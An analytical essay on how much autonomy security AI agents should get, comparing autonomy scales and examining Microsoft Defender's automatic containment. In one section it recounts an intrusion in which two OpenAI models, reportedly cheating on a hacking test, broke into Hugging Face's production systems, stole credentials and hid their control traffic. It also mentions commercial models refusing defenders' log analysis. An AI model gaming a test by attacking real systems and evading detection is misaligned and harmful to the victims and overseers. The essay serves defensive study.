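However, the exercises didn't test the levels. The researchers don't report running the same attacks at different levels, so the time savings may have come mostly from automatic log searches, which CyberAlly could do just as well at Level 1. They also give no count of false containments, which matters because a 90-minute response is better than an eight-hour one only if it usually contains the right machine. Analysts did have to reverse some unintended blocks.

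### One assistant on four scales

CyberAlly did several kinds of work with different amounts of supervision, so it is a good test of whether the published scales agree. Two more scales come from industry. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) sketched six levels and asked for criticism. He wrote it for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group he co-founded and runs. At Level 0, the AI only informs people. A person approves each action at Level 1 and a whole plan at Level 2. The AI decides within set boundaries at Level 3 and across a broad area at Level 4, while people watch for anomalies. At Level 5, it sets its own goals, which Reavis considers unsuitable for any business today.

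The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) defines four levels of autonomy: observe, advise, act with approval, and act autonomously. It mainly advises companies to match the controls to the level. An agent that only summarizes documents needs little more than limited data access, logging and basic testing. One that acts alone needs continuous monitoring, fast rollback and a circuit breaker, which stops the agent when it crosses a threshold. Gartner warns that companies that treat every agent alike will restrict the simple ones too much and the powerful ones too little. It also separates an agent's level from the scope of its access, which is the same as distinguishing autonomy from authority.

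| What CyberAlly did | Security Autonomy Matrix | Mohsin and colleagues | Reavis | Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested checking a workstation's logs | L1 | Level 1 | Level 0 | Level 2 |
| Restarted a service after an analyst approved | L2 | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 3 |
| Isolated computers under agreed rules while analysts supervised | L3 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 4 |

All four scales put the three jobs in the same order, but their level numbers don't match. On Gartner's scale, "Level 3" means that a person approves every action, while on the other three it means that nobody does. A company that buys a "Level 3" agent should ask which scale the label refers to.

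The scales also divide autonomy into levels differently. Gartner has one level for all independent action, so an agent that may isolate five workstations and an agent that may isolate anything share a level and differ only in their guardrails. Only Reavis has a separate level for approving a plan. That level describes a common situation in a SOC, where an analyst looks at a list of forty compromised accounts and approves disabling all of them with one click. The matrix would count this as L2 if the analyst had checked each account, but the single approval doesn't show whether they did.

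Assigning a single autonomy level to the whole assistant works worst. Mohsin and colleagues introduce CyberAlly as a Level 2 system that needs approval for major actions, but later describe it reaching Level 3 for low-risk tasks. Someone who read only the first label would expect an analyst to approve every block in advance, but analysts were undoing some blocks afterward.

### From undersea robots to self-driving cars

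Scales like these go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. Murky water and delayed signals made it hard to steer a mechanical arm by hand, so engineers wanted the computer to do parts of the job. In one experimental system of the period, an operator could record the movements for taking a nut off a bolt, have the computer repeat them, and take back control by pulling the control stick.

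Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation. At the lowest, the person does everything. Next, the computer offers options, then narrows them down, then suggests one. At the fifth level it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead. At the tenth it decides everything and ignores the person. None of the four modern scales has a separate level for the veto window, although it would suit many response actions. For example, an agent could announce that it will isolate a server in two minutes unless an analyst stops it. The analyst could then prevent a mistake, but the response wouldn't be held up if they were asleep.

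Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the single scale into four in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), with one scale each for gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They argued that designers could automate each stage to a different degree. In the clerk's case, an agent might collect and interpret the logs on its own, recommend isolating the computer, and leave an analyst to isolate it. The matrix also sets several levels for one agent, but it divides the work by what an action changes instead of by the stage of the decision.

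The modern scales take their form from the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE, an engineering association. These run from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, full automation. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Reavis copied the format because regulators, manufacturers and insurers already share it, and he wanted a common vocabulary for AI agents too.

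The matrix's guide gives the similarity of these scales as a reason to use five levels. This is weak support, since the matrix and the scales from Mohsin and colleagues and from Reavis are similar largely because all three were adapted from the SAE levels. Driving is also an imperfect model for security work, because a driver supervises one vehicle, while an analyst may supervise an agent working on hundreds of computers at once.

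### The case against levels

By 2012 the US military had paid for many studies of autonomy levels for drones and other unmanned vehicles. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed them, called them "counter-productive," and recommended that the Department of Defense stop using levels.

Its main objection was that a single level describes a whole system badly. A drone may navigate by itself while a person controls its sensors, so it is at two levels at once, and the division of control may change between takeoff and landing. The task force also thought that levels drew attention to the machine and away from how the machine and its operator work together. Designers who treated higher levels as the goal added individual functions without making the whole system more resilient. The task force wanted designers instead to list which decisions the computer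 makes and which the person makes, for each phase of a mission and each rank of user, and to state the trade-offs, such as whether a design that works best in expected situations becomes brittle in unexpected ones.

Setting a level for each kind of action answers the first part of this objection. A row with Read L4, Write L3 and Delete L2 describes an agent at three levels at once, and different workflows can have different rows. The residual-risk column also shows some trade-offs. Parasuraman and colleagues had proposed separate levels for separate functions twelve years before the task force reported, so its criticism was always stronger against single labels than against levels in general.

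Giving each action its own level does less to address how the person and the machine work together. Suppose two companies both keep isolation at L2. An analyst at the first gets two requests an hour with the evidence attached, while an analyst at the second gets forty an hour with only a computer's name on each. The companies' rows in the matrix could be identical, yet the first analyst will catch many more mistakes. Gartner similarly warns that approvals can degrade under time pressure and fatigue. A company could capture these differences by recording in the gate column how many requests each approver handles and what evidence comes with them.

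A fixed level also makes it hard to account for changes over time. Reavis suggests that an agent might drop from Level 3 to Level 1 during a security incident. That makes sense for an agent that pays invoices, but a security agent does its most urgent work during incidents, when the drop would slow its response to an active intruder. Evidence that someone has tampered with a security agent's inputs would be a better reason to lower its level.

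### No evidence yet on incidents

None of these scales comes with evidence that using it reduces security incidents or outages. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they discover only after something goes wrong. Even if this prediction comes true, it won't show that companies with a scale did better than companies without one.

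*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a laboratory experiment in which people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Automating the execution of decisions improved their performance while the automation worked, but made it harder for them to recover when it failed. If the same holds in a SOC, analysts who have stopped isolating computers by hand may be slow to take over when their agent breaks. But the experiment compared designs on one task, so it doesn't show whether writing levels of autonomy in a table would prevent an outage.

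The matrix's own metrics would help only a little. Four of the five track the upkeep of the record, such as overdue renewals and permissions that don't match the table. The fifth counts incidents traced to an action that a row allowed, which is useful within one company but doesn't allow comparison with companies that don't use the matrix. A fairer test would measure false containments per thousand actions and how long real intruders stay active, both before and after a company adopts a scale. Both measures are needed because a company could eliminate its agents' mistakes by putting every action at L0, which would give intruders as much time as they had before the company used agents.

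## The July 2026 intrusion by an AI agent and the argument from attack speed

Advocates of delegation argue that attacks have become too fast for an analyst to approve every isolation. If intruders need days to do serious harm, a company loses little by waiting for that approval. In July 2026, AI models broke into a company's live systems without anyone approving their individual steps, so the argument can be checked against a real case.

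### A weekend at Hugging Face

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system." Hugging Face didn't yet know whose system it was. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that OpenAI came forward on July 21. The intruders were two of OpenAI's models, which were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking ability.

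*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which draws on the company's later technical report, dates the attack's first recovered action to Thursday, July 9. The SANS Institute, a training organization, describes three days of automated probing that blended into the victim's own automation. SANS doesn't name the victim, but the details match Hugging Face. Rob T. Lee, who helped write the industry's post-mortem, explains in a SANS post that each probe was too minor to escalate by itself. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that Hugging Face's defenses also blocked several days of attempts to trick its servers into making requests for the intruder, but nobody reacted.

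The agents got into the production systems on Saturday, July 11. They uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on a dataset-processing machine, took control of the machine, collected credentials, and moved into several clusters (groups of servers managed together). SANS puts the full parallel attack on day four, which would be Sunday. By then the agents were starting many workloads at once, using stolen service account tokens, and hiding their control traffic inside ordinary public services. SANS reports about 20,000 commands in total. The technical report's daily counts total 17,613 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average.

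Detection software raised alerts that weekend, but at the wrong severity, so nobody on call got a page. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday, July 13. Its staff then replaced the affected credentials, began a wider rotation as a precaution, and rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean copies. Lee explains that the agents had scattered test code that responders couldn't tell apart from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), so rebuilding was safer than trying to sort them.

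The agents reached five customer datasets and a stored secret containing 136 keys, and they obtained permission to change some source code. Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had reached its users.

### What delegated authority would have changed

An automatic responder could have acted during the probing. Kaspersky suggests temporarily blocking a user or system that generates an unusual burst of errors, such as hundreds of failed logins within ten minutes across four systems. But a short block might only have slowed these agents, because they worked from many short-lived machines and could have tried again from another.

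The best opportunity to contain the intrusion was on Saturday, when the agents controlled one processing machine and hadn't yet spread. Isolating it would have delayed some dataset processing, but this matters little if other machines can take over the queue. Once the agents had stolen credentials, a responder would have needed authority to cancel service account tokens as well as isolate the machine, and cancelling a token by mistake can stop whole applications.

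Software with permission to isolate machines on high-severity alerts would have done nothing that weekend, because the alerts were wrongly rated below high severity. If they had been rated correctly, a person might have been fast enough. The agents were inside for about two and a half days, so an on-call engineer who took an hour to wake up, investigate and isolate the machine would have prevented most of that access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

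Decoys would have made the decision easier for a person or a program. The defenders told other security leaders that they should have planted some, such as fake credentials that no employee or program has a reason to use. An agent that tries every credential it finds is likely to try a fake one early. An alert from a fake credential has a *p* close to 1 in the formula for acting without approval, so isolating the machine immediately makes sense even if a mistake would be fairly disruptive.

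Delegation would have helped less with the clean-up. The intruders had already lost access by then, and replacing every credential and rebuilding a third of the infrastructure can cause an outage if done in the wrong order.

### The argument from speed

The July intrusion is therefore weak evidence that approval takes too long, since nobody was asked to approve anything until after the weekend. The general argument could still be right. It has two premises and a conclusion:

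1. Attacks now finish faster than people can approve a response.
2. Containment that comes late fails.
3. Containment therefore must not wait for approval.

In an opinion essay for The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, the author argues that AI can help defenders notice and interpret an attack faster, but the response can't go faster than the person who has to decide on it. An attacker who lets software decide doesn't have that limit. Review can also become a formality when the reviewer can't check the software's reasoning in the time available, so *r*, the reviewer's catch rate, falls toward zero.

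The essay's main data come from the Zero Day Clock, a tracker of how long attackers take to exploit a software flaw after someone publishes it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. This decline is a strong reason to install patches faster, but containment depends on how long defenders have once an intruder is inside, which the data don't measure.

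### How fast intruders spread

The usual measure of attack speed is breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026), a company that sells EDR software, defines it as the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Among criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls that average a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

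These figures support a weaker version of the first premise. A breakout is the start of an attack's spread, and the intruder may still need hours to steal data or encrypt a network. The average also covers only the more successful attacks, because intruders whom defenders stopped on the first machine never broke out. The 27-second case is the fastest in a year's data, so it is a poor basis for a general policy.

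The newer figures in CrowdStrike's August report measure other things. CrowdStrike found that hackers linked to China exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of a public demonstration, and that a campaign to steal access to language models made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. The report is hard to compare with earlier editions because, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), it counts automated attacks for the first time.

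Based on its own analysis of research from MIT, Horizon3 and CrowdStrike, SANS estimates that AI gains higher privileges and moves between machines about 47 times faster than human benchmarks. Because the ratio combines separate studies, it is reliable only if the AI and the people faced similar networks, and SANS's summary doesn't show that they did. At that ratio, the 29-minute average breakout time would fall to 37 seconds. That may be realistic for an AI that already knows a path through the network. The July agents issued commands quickly, but many were part of failed attempts, and the whole campaign took days.

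### A budget of 29 minutes

In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, criticizes the speed argument but accepts that time is short. In his view, a 29-minute average gives the whole organization less than 29 minutes from the first alert to containment, and the SOC's analysis is only part of that. Another team often has to agree to the response, which adds a delay; the Co-op and Marks and Spencer cases of 2025 are relevant here. If carrying out the response takes 30 minutes, even instant analysis would not allow the organization to contain the average intruder in time.

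Prophet Security's *The Hugging Face Breach* estimates that an analyst can fully investigate 20 to 30 alerts in a shift, or one every 16 to 24 minutes if the shift lasts eight hours. Hutchins calculates that a leading language model would need between 20 seconds and 4.5 minutes to process attack data as long as his article. Based on these figures, a rough time budget for responding to an intrusion might allow 20 minutes for an analyst's investigation and two for an agent's. The other figures in the budget are invented: an alert appears one minute after the intruder gets in, an analyst responds in five minutes by day and 20 at night, approval from the IT team takes 15 minutes, and isolating the machine takes one.

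To estimate how many intruders would escape, suppose also that an intruder still confined to the first machine has the same chance of breaking out in each minute. With an average breakout time of 29 minutes, the share who have broken out by minute *t* is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/29).

| Who decides | Isolated by day | Already out | Isolated at night | Already out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst investigates, IT team approves | 42 min | 77% | 57 min | 86% |
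| Analyst investigates and isolates | 27 min | 61% | 42 min | 77% |
| Agent investigates, analyst approves | 9 min | 27% | 24 min | 56% |
| Agent investigates and isolates | 4 min | 13% | 4 min | 13% |
| Fixed EDR rule isolates | 2 min | 7% | 2 min | 7% |

During the day, most of the improvement comes from faster investigation. Letting an agent gather the evidence cuts the share of intruders who escape from 61% to 27%, even though an analyst still approves the isolation. Removing the approval step lowers the share by only another 14 percentage points. At night, removing it lowers the share by 43 points, because the analyst has to wake up first. A company with a staffed SOC might therefore require approval during working hours and let the agent isolate workstations without it at night.

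Real breakout times probably don't follow such a tidy curve, so the percentages are only a guide. The table also covers only the isolation of one machine. If the intruder has already copied a password or session token, containment also requires invalidating it.

None of these arrangements would stop the 27-second intruder, who breaks out before the alert appears. Only measures already in place can do that, such as a firewall rule that keeps workstations from connecting to one another.

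### When late containment still helps

The second premise, that late containment fails, is most convincing for ransomware. An intruder who controls a domain controller can encrypt machines across the network, and isolating the first laptop afterward does almost nothing. Data theft can also be over quickly, and containment can't recover copied files. Hutchins cites a CrowdStrike case in which theft began within four minutes.

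In July, though, containment prevented further harm despite coming more than two days after the agents entered production. The agents were still active and had permission to change source code. If they had used that permission, altered software might have reached Hugging Face's users. The late containment left the company with a large rebuilding job, but the company would have been much worse off without it.

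In the cost formula, faster attackers raise *D*, the loss from waiting, but not *C*, the harm from a wrong action. In the earlier example, wrongly isolating the server cost $3 million and waiting cost $200,000. Acting at once becomes cheaper than asking if the cost of waiting rises above about $267,000, which a faster intruder could easily cause. If the server ran a hospital's records and wrongly isolating it cost $30 million, the threshold would be about $2.7 million.

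So the conclusion follows for actions that do little harm if they're wrong, and that group gradually grows as attacks get faster. It doesn't follow for containment in general, and the Cipher Brief essay doesn't claim that it does. The essay recommends that humans make the decisions in most work, and it calls for rules that distinguish reversible from irreversible actions and narrow from broad consequences. It also concludes that when a reviewer can't meaningfully check a decision, more of the responsibility falls on the people who built the system and set its authority.

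### Old worms and new agents

Hutchins first objects that fast automated attacks are not new. In 1988, the Morris worm infected about 10% of the internet in less than a day. In 2003, SQL Slammer doubled its number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. A language model is slow by comparison. Hutchins estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting.

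Breakout times were also falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. CrowdStrike reports that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose 89%, but Hutchins finds little evidence that AI made intruders break out sooner. He argues that most networks have a few common weaknesses that a simple script could exploit, such as administrators who log in to ordinary employees' computers and leave a reusable password hash behind. Criminals haven't bothered to automate this step because they already succeed often enough by hand.

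This history weakens the claim that AI created the problem, but it does add to the case for acting without approval. If worms in 2003 could spread faster than any analyst could respond, companies have needed some automatic containment for more than 20 years. Human intruders, with a 29-minute average, are also fast enough to make a slow approval process fail.

The comparison with worms is also limited because a worm repeats a few fixed techniques, so one patch or firewall rule can stop every copy. The July agents kept trying different approaches until one worked. The attack succeeded even though Joshua Wright, a SANS instructor, found no new techniques and some baffling repetition in it, according to SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*. Lee, quoted in The Stack's *A Hugging Face post-mortem, Microsoft's AI security move*, said that "autonomy changed the speed, not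 the weaknesses." Defenders can prepare by fixing those weaknesses, but they may have to fix more of them, since a persistent agent can test far more paths than a person would have the patience to try.

### How rare AI-run attacks are

Hutchins also says that AI-run attacks are extremely rare and that news coverage exaggerates them. One of his examples is PromptLock, a university research project that news sites called the first AI-powered ransomware, although nobody had used it in a real attack.

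The public record mostly supports him on the numbers. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) notes that earlier attackers used AI for individual tasks, such as writing code or phishing emails. No criminal was behind the July intrusion. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance told the SANS panel that month that no adversary had yet deliberately directed such a model at a victim.

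But Mogull's statement may already have been too strong. In May, the security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion in which an AI agent apparently did everything after the initial break-in. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes how the attacker entered through a data science tool, stole cloud credentials, and copied a database in less than an hour. A reader's comment at Schneier on Security's *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026) also links to an August CNN report of AI agents attacking government systems in Taiwan. A comment is weak evidence, but the Sysdig case alone shows that criminals or spies can carry out such attacks without a laboratory accident.

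Hutchins relies on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute to argue that AI attackers aren't very capable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of 32 steps on average. The network had deliberate weaknesses and no active defenders. Hutchins puts the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success and thinks an attacker could hire people for that much.

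That test is a poor guide to the present. The model's results were still improving when it reached its budget limit, and developers have released stronger models since. Two OpenAI models then got into Hugging Face's production network, which had both detection software and a security team. Costs and access are also changing. Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs told Axios, in *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), that developers of the leading models can filter out hacking requests, but nobody can add filters to downloaded copies of open-weight models. He expects hackers to first use agents to make their existing operations cheaper and faster.

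Even if AI-run attacks stay rare, that would not justify keeping a slow approval process, because the 29-minute average comes from ordinary criminal intrusions. Their rarity is a better argument against buying an expensive AI product specifically to counter AI attackers.

### Which software should decide

Hutchins's remedy starts with prevention. Windows can store login credentials where malware can't read them and give every computer a different administrator password, so that one stolen password doesn't open the rest. For intruders who get past these measures, he recommends automatically isolating the computer and locking the account as soon as EDR detects something as clearly malicious as credential theft. His reasons are that, in his experience, ordinary work almost never sets off such an alert, and that a ransomware attack can't be undone.

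Hutchins and The Cipher Brief's author therefore agree that some containment should happen without approval. Hutchins would isolate the accounts clerk's computer and lock the account before anyone woke up. His reasoning is less convincing for servers and service accounts, because he weighs the risk of a ransomed network against one employee losing a few minutes.

The remaining dispute is over which software should make the decision. Hutchins wants a fixed rule, which is faster than a language model and already a feature of nearly every EDR product. He also thinks defense is harder for AI than attack. An attacking agent learns at once whether a step worked, while a defending agent has to determine where the intruder is, what they have stolen and whether containment succeeded, all without disrupting the business.

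The July intrusion gives some support to each side. Hugging Face's responders first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models, which refused to analyze them because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. A company whose response depends on a commercial model could meet the same refusal during an attack, a problem that fixed rules don't have. The fake rootkits are another reason for caution, since they might have led an agent to isolate healthy machines.

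A language model helped Hugging Face find the intrusion by sorting through its security data, where connections among many weak signals exposed the attack. A rule that examines one alert at a time would have missed that pattern, and the post-mortem recommends looking for activity that connects across systems. But such patterns are more ambiguous evidence than a stolen decoy credential. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) reports that in early 2026, AI agents on company computers set off CrowdStrike's detection leads at 2.5 times the rate of people. As companies run more of their own agents, harmless automation will look more like an intrusion, and a model that acts on patterns of activity will have more chances to isolate the wrong machine.

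## Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption, which acts without approval

Microsoft Defender, a widely used family of security products, already acts on such patterns without human approval. Its automatic attack disruption feature, introduced in November 2022, disables accounts and cuts off computers while an attack is under way, and staff find out afterward. By November 2026, it was disrupting about 68,000 attacks a month across all customers, according to Microsoft's *defender news*.

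### From scattered signals to containment

The system combines related signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, works out which computers and accounts the attacker controls, and then contains them. Trained models make these judgments, including neural networks, decision trees and small language models. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* explains that a single alert can't reliably distinguish a stolen account moving between machines from a developer with three remote sessions open. Unlike Hutchins's fixed rule, which would act on one very clear alert, Defender can act on several weaker ones that fit together.

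Microsoft reports that Defender took 128 seconds to isolate an employee's computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, after two detection engines flagged malicious code on it at 09:23:20. Defender spent 102 seconds correlating the alerts and choosing a response, began isolating the computer 14 seconds later, and finished 12 seconds after that.

Microsoft distinguishes four main actions, whose names are easy to confuse:

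| Action | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a device | Other computers running Defender refuse its traffic | Its connections to the internet and to computers without Defender |
| Isolate a device | Defender's software on the device blocks nearly all its traffic | The link to Defender, plus any exceptions the company has set |
| Contain a user | Computers running Defender refuse the account's logins, file access and connections | The account itself, which still works elsewhere |
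| Disable a user | The company's directory of accounts refuses new logins | Sessions that are already open |

Containing the accounts clerk's laptop does almost nothing if it is in a café, because no nearby computer runs the company's copy of Defender. Isolation works anywhere but needs Defender's software on the machine, so containment is the only option for an unknown laptop that an intruder has plugged into the office network. Microsoft says containing a user works even on a domain administrator, so an intruder with the most powerful kind of account still can't use it to reach protected computers.

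### Limits, exclusions and release

Automatic isolation has been in preview since May 2026 and works only on workstations. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that isolation ends automatically after a set period. If the computer is offline, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days. An employee who closes a laptop on Friday evening could therefore lose the connection on Monday morning, possibly after an analyst has dismissed the alert.

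Defender only partially blocks critical servers. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes this for domain controllers and for servers that assign network addresses. However, Defender can also act on weaker signals on these servers. DorFenigshtein (2025), in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, reasons that they have little routine activity, so any alert on them is more likely to be real. This is sensible, but it means Defender acts on less evidence where a mistake could do the most harm. The partial block has to be narrow enough to compensate for that lower threshold.

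A company can exclude particular users, network addresses or groups of devices. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because it weakens protection. Excluding a group of devices also turns off Defender's other automatic responses for that group. A hospital therefore can't use the group setting to stop Defender from cutting off a surgical tablet while still letting it quarantine files there.

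Staff can release a computer or re-enable an account from the incident page, although Microsoft warns that doing so too early could let the attacker resume. Some companies run a script that checks that every current employee has a working account, and Microsoft notes that such a script could also re-enable an account that Defender disabled during an attack.

### A ransomware attack through group policy

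Microsoft has described in detail one attack on a large educational institution with a couple of thousand devices. The attacker already had a domain administrator's account and started from a computer that Defender didn't monitor.

On the first day, the attacker mapped the network and Defender raised alerts. On the second, the attacker stole more privileged credentials and began moving between machines. Defender then acted against five accounts, blocking thousands of login and access attempts.

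The attacker still had other accounts and used them on the fifth day to abuse group policy, a Windows feature that lets administrators push settings to many computers at once. The first policy turned off some of Defender's protections. Defender detected the tampering and paused new group policies on the devices the attacker could reach, which kept the first policy off about 85% of them. About ten minutes later, the attacker issued a second policy to make each computer copy and run the ransomware, but no computer was encrypted this way.

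But the attacker was also sending ransomware directly across the network from compromised accounts, which encrypted some machines before Defender contained more than a dozen further accounts and devices. Microsoft reports that 700 devices applied the pause and that about 97% of the devices the attacker tried to encrypt were protected. If those 700 devices are the 97%, the attacker encrypted about 22 devices.

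The ten-minute gap is good evidence for acting without approval. In less time than many approvals take, an analyst would have had to notice the tampering, recognize it as preparation for ransomware and get permission to pause group policy across the institution. But the automatic response delayed the attack without ending it. Nearly three days passed between Defender's first containment and the ransomware, which was long enough for staff to look for the attacker's other accounts. Microsoft, which chose and reported this case, does not say what the staff did during those days or whether the pause delayed any legitimate policy changes.

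Pausing group policy before the ransomware arrived is an example of predictive shielding, in which Defender restricts what an attacker is likely to use next. Defender can also restrict an account whose password an intruder has probably stolen but hasn't yet used. Microsoft turned on predictive shielding partway through an attack on a public-sector organization in summer 2025. Until then, Defender had been blocking accounts as the attacker misused them, and the attacker kept switching to new ones. Afterward, Defender contained a top-level administrator account before the attacker could use it, and the campaign stopped on July 28.

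The software has considerably more authority when it acts on predictions. An administrator can lose access because they once logged in to a computer that an intruder later took over. This is a false containment unless an account counts as part of the attack once its password is stolen, even if the password is never used.

### What 99% confidence means

The figure of at least 99% that Microsoft reports for automatic containment is the precision of its detectors:

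precision = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + false alarms)

If each detection leads to one action and precision is at least 99%, 68,000 disruptions a month would include up to 680 mistakes, or about 8,000 a year. This is a rough estimate because one disruption can involve a dozen accounts and devices.

Precision also doesn't account for missed attacks. If Defender contained 9,900 real attacks and missed another 9,900, its precision could still be 99%. Defender has missed some attacks. DorFenigshtein writes that when Microsoft began using more information about critical servers, Defender would previously have missed 40% of the incidents this triggered.

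An average across all customers also doesn't show Defender's precision at any one of them. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 actions are at companies with ordinary networks, where 0.5% are wrong, and the other 100 are at companies with unusual software, where half are wrong. Each group has about 50 mistakes, so overall precision is 99% even though precision at the second group is only 50%.

Finally, precision counts every mistake equally. Wrongly isolating 99 workstations would cost about $30,000 at the earlier figure of $300 each. If the hundredth mistake disabled the account that runs a retailer's ordering system and cost $3 million, it would cost about 100 times as much as the other 99 combined.

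Microsoft decides whether a detection was correct by combining model outputs, evidence from its other products and reviews by its own experts. *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) also reports 99% precision for attack disruption, based on customer feedback and manual review. Both authors work at Microsoft, and customer feedback can be sparse. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes another Defender agent, which only raises alerts. Tens of thousands of customers had that agent, but the study collected 1,088 grades from 208 organizations over 120 days. The agent's precision was 80.1%.

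What happens to a disabled account afterward doesn't reliably show whether Defender was right to disable it, either. *Level up your defense* (eyalh, 2025), written by a Microsoft employee, says that security teams re-enable most accounts after investigating. They would do that whether or not the account had been compromised. In one example, 44% of the accounts were still disabled two weeks later, which Microsoft took as a sign that nobody needed them. That may be right, but then nobody would have complained if Defender had disabled some of them by mistake.

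One wrong disruption could also make another more likely. The 2024 paper describes a system that scores how likely files, addresses and other items are to be malicious, and Defender uses those scores to help decide when to disrupt an attack. An alert that has already led to a disruption starts with the maximum score, which spreads to the items connected to it. The system limits this effect by letting connections expire. The link between an alert and an IP address, for example, lasts at most 12 hours.

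Even so, the 99% figure is plausible as an average, since Microsoft tests detectors before release and has far more data than any customer.

### Reports from outside Microsoft

Nobody outside Microsoft seems to have published a false containment rate for Defender, and trackr.live notes that Microsoft hasn't published one for the whole deployment either. Customers' reports are few and mixed. On a Microsoft forum in 2024, one user wrote that attack disruption had rarely triggered and was fully justified each time. In a comment on *Automatically disrupt adversary-in-the-middle (AiTM) attacks with XDR* (eyalh, 2023), another customer complained that Defender was grouping unrelated website visits, some of them legitimate, into one supposed attack. That complaint was about detection, and the customer didn't report that Defender had disabled anyone's account.

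The clearest report of disruption comes from a real attack in spring 2025, described in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). An employee typed a password into a phishing site, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realize Defender was doing this, so they mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership. The incident is a success on the precision measure. A clearer message to the analysts would have prevented the emergency, but a more accurate detector would not have. Marcio Enriquez, who reported the case in a SANS Institute paper, also showed that an attacker could provoke Defender into disabling accounts.

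A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) offers a rough comparison, though it tested a language model instead of Defender. When the model isolated anything it judged malicious with at least 80% confidence, it took 16 actions a day, two of them wrong. Raising the threshold to 95% reduced this to 14 actions a day with 1.3 mistakes, about 9% of the total. A model's stated confidence can therefore exceed its measured precision, so a buyer should ask which a vendor is quoting.

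Precision doesn't measure how many attacks go uncontained. In the same simulation, automatic containment at the 80% threshold took a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 when a person reviewed every alert. But it contained only 17 attacks, compared with 32 under human review, partly because the model classified some real attacks as harmless.

### When the vendor's default makes the decision

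Attack disruption needs no configuration by the security team, which the 2023 post by eyalh presents as an advantage. Defender can act once a company has the right licenses and has installed the necessary products. Automatic isolation is also on by default, according to trackr.live.

Microsoft extended this approach in November 2026. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* (2026) describes shields, which are temporary restrictions that protect a computer with a known flaw until someone installs the patch. Microsoft found that 38% of critical flaws remain unpatched for more than five days. Before any attack, an AI agent proposes a shield, simulates its effects using 90 days of the organization's real activity, and waits for approval. During an attack, Defender applies shields by itself and tries to preserve normal business traffic. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) confirms that the feature is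 on by default, though still in preview.

The same kind of change is therefore at L2 on the matrix's scale normally and at L3 during an attack. Reavis suggested the opposite, lowering autonomy during incidents. The drawback is that during an attack, nobody at the company reviews the expected disruption before the change takes effect.

Some customers may not know how much they have delegated. One version of Defender's "semi" automation setting requires approval for all remediation, such as removing malicious files, but attack disruption still acts without approval. An administrator could choose this setting and wrongly believe that a person approves everything. In a comment on the 2023 post, one customer asked how to check whether automatic response was on for user accounts, since the settings mentioned only folders. In *Disable Defender for Identity Automation*, mtcsb (2024) wanted Defender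 to detect attacks without responding but couldn't find a way to set that up. Customers can turn off vulnerability shielding themselves, but to opt out of attack disruption completely, they have to open a support case and briefly explain why.

A security manager who has read the documentation, chosen the exclusions and left the feature on has delegated the authority. If nobody at the company knew about the feature, Microsoft made the decision and the company only failed to reverse it.

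There is a good argument for letting Microsoft decide. The company told CSO Online that opting out "materially increases risk", because a few extra minutes can matter in some attacks. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, considers automatic isolation most important for organizations with under-resourced security teams, though he says it needs careful tuning. Those teams are probably the least likely to turn the feature on themselves, so making it opt-in would leave many of them without its protection.

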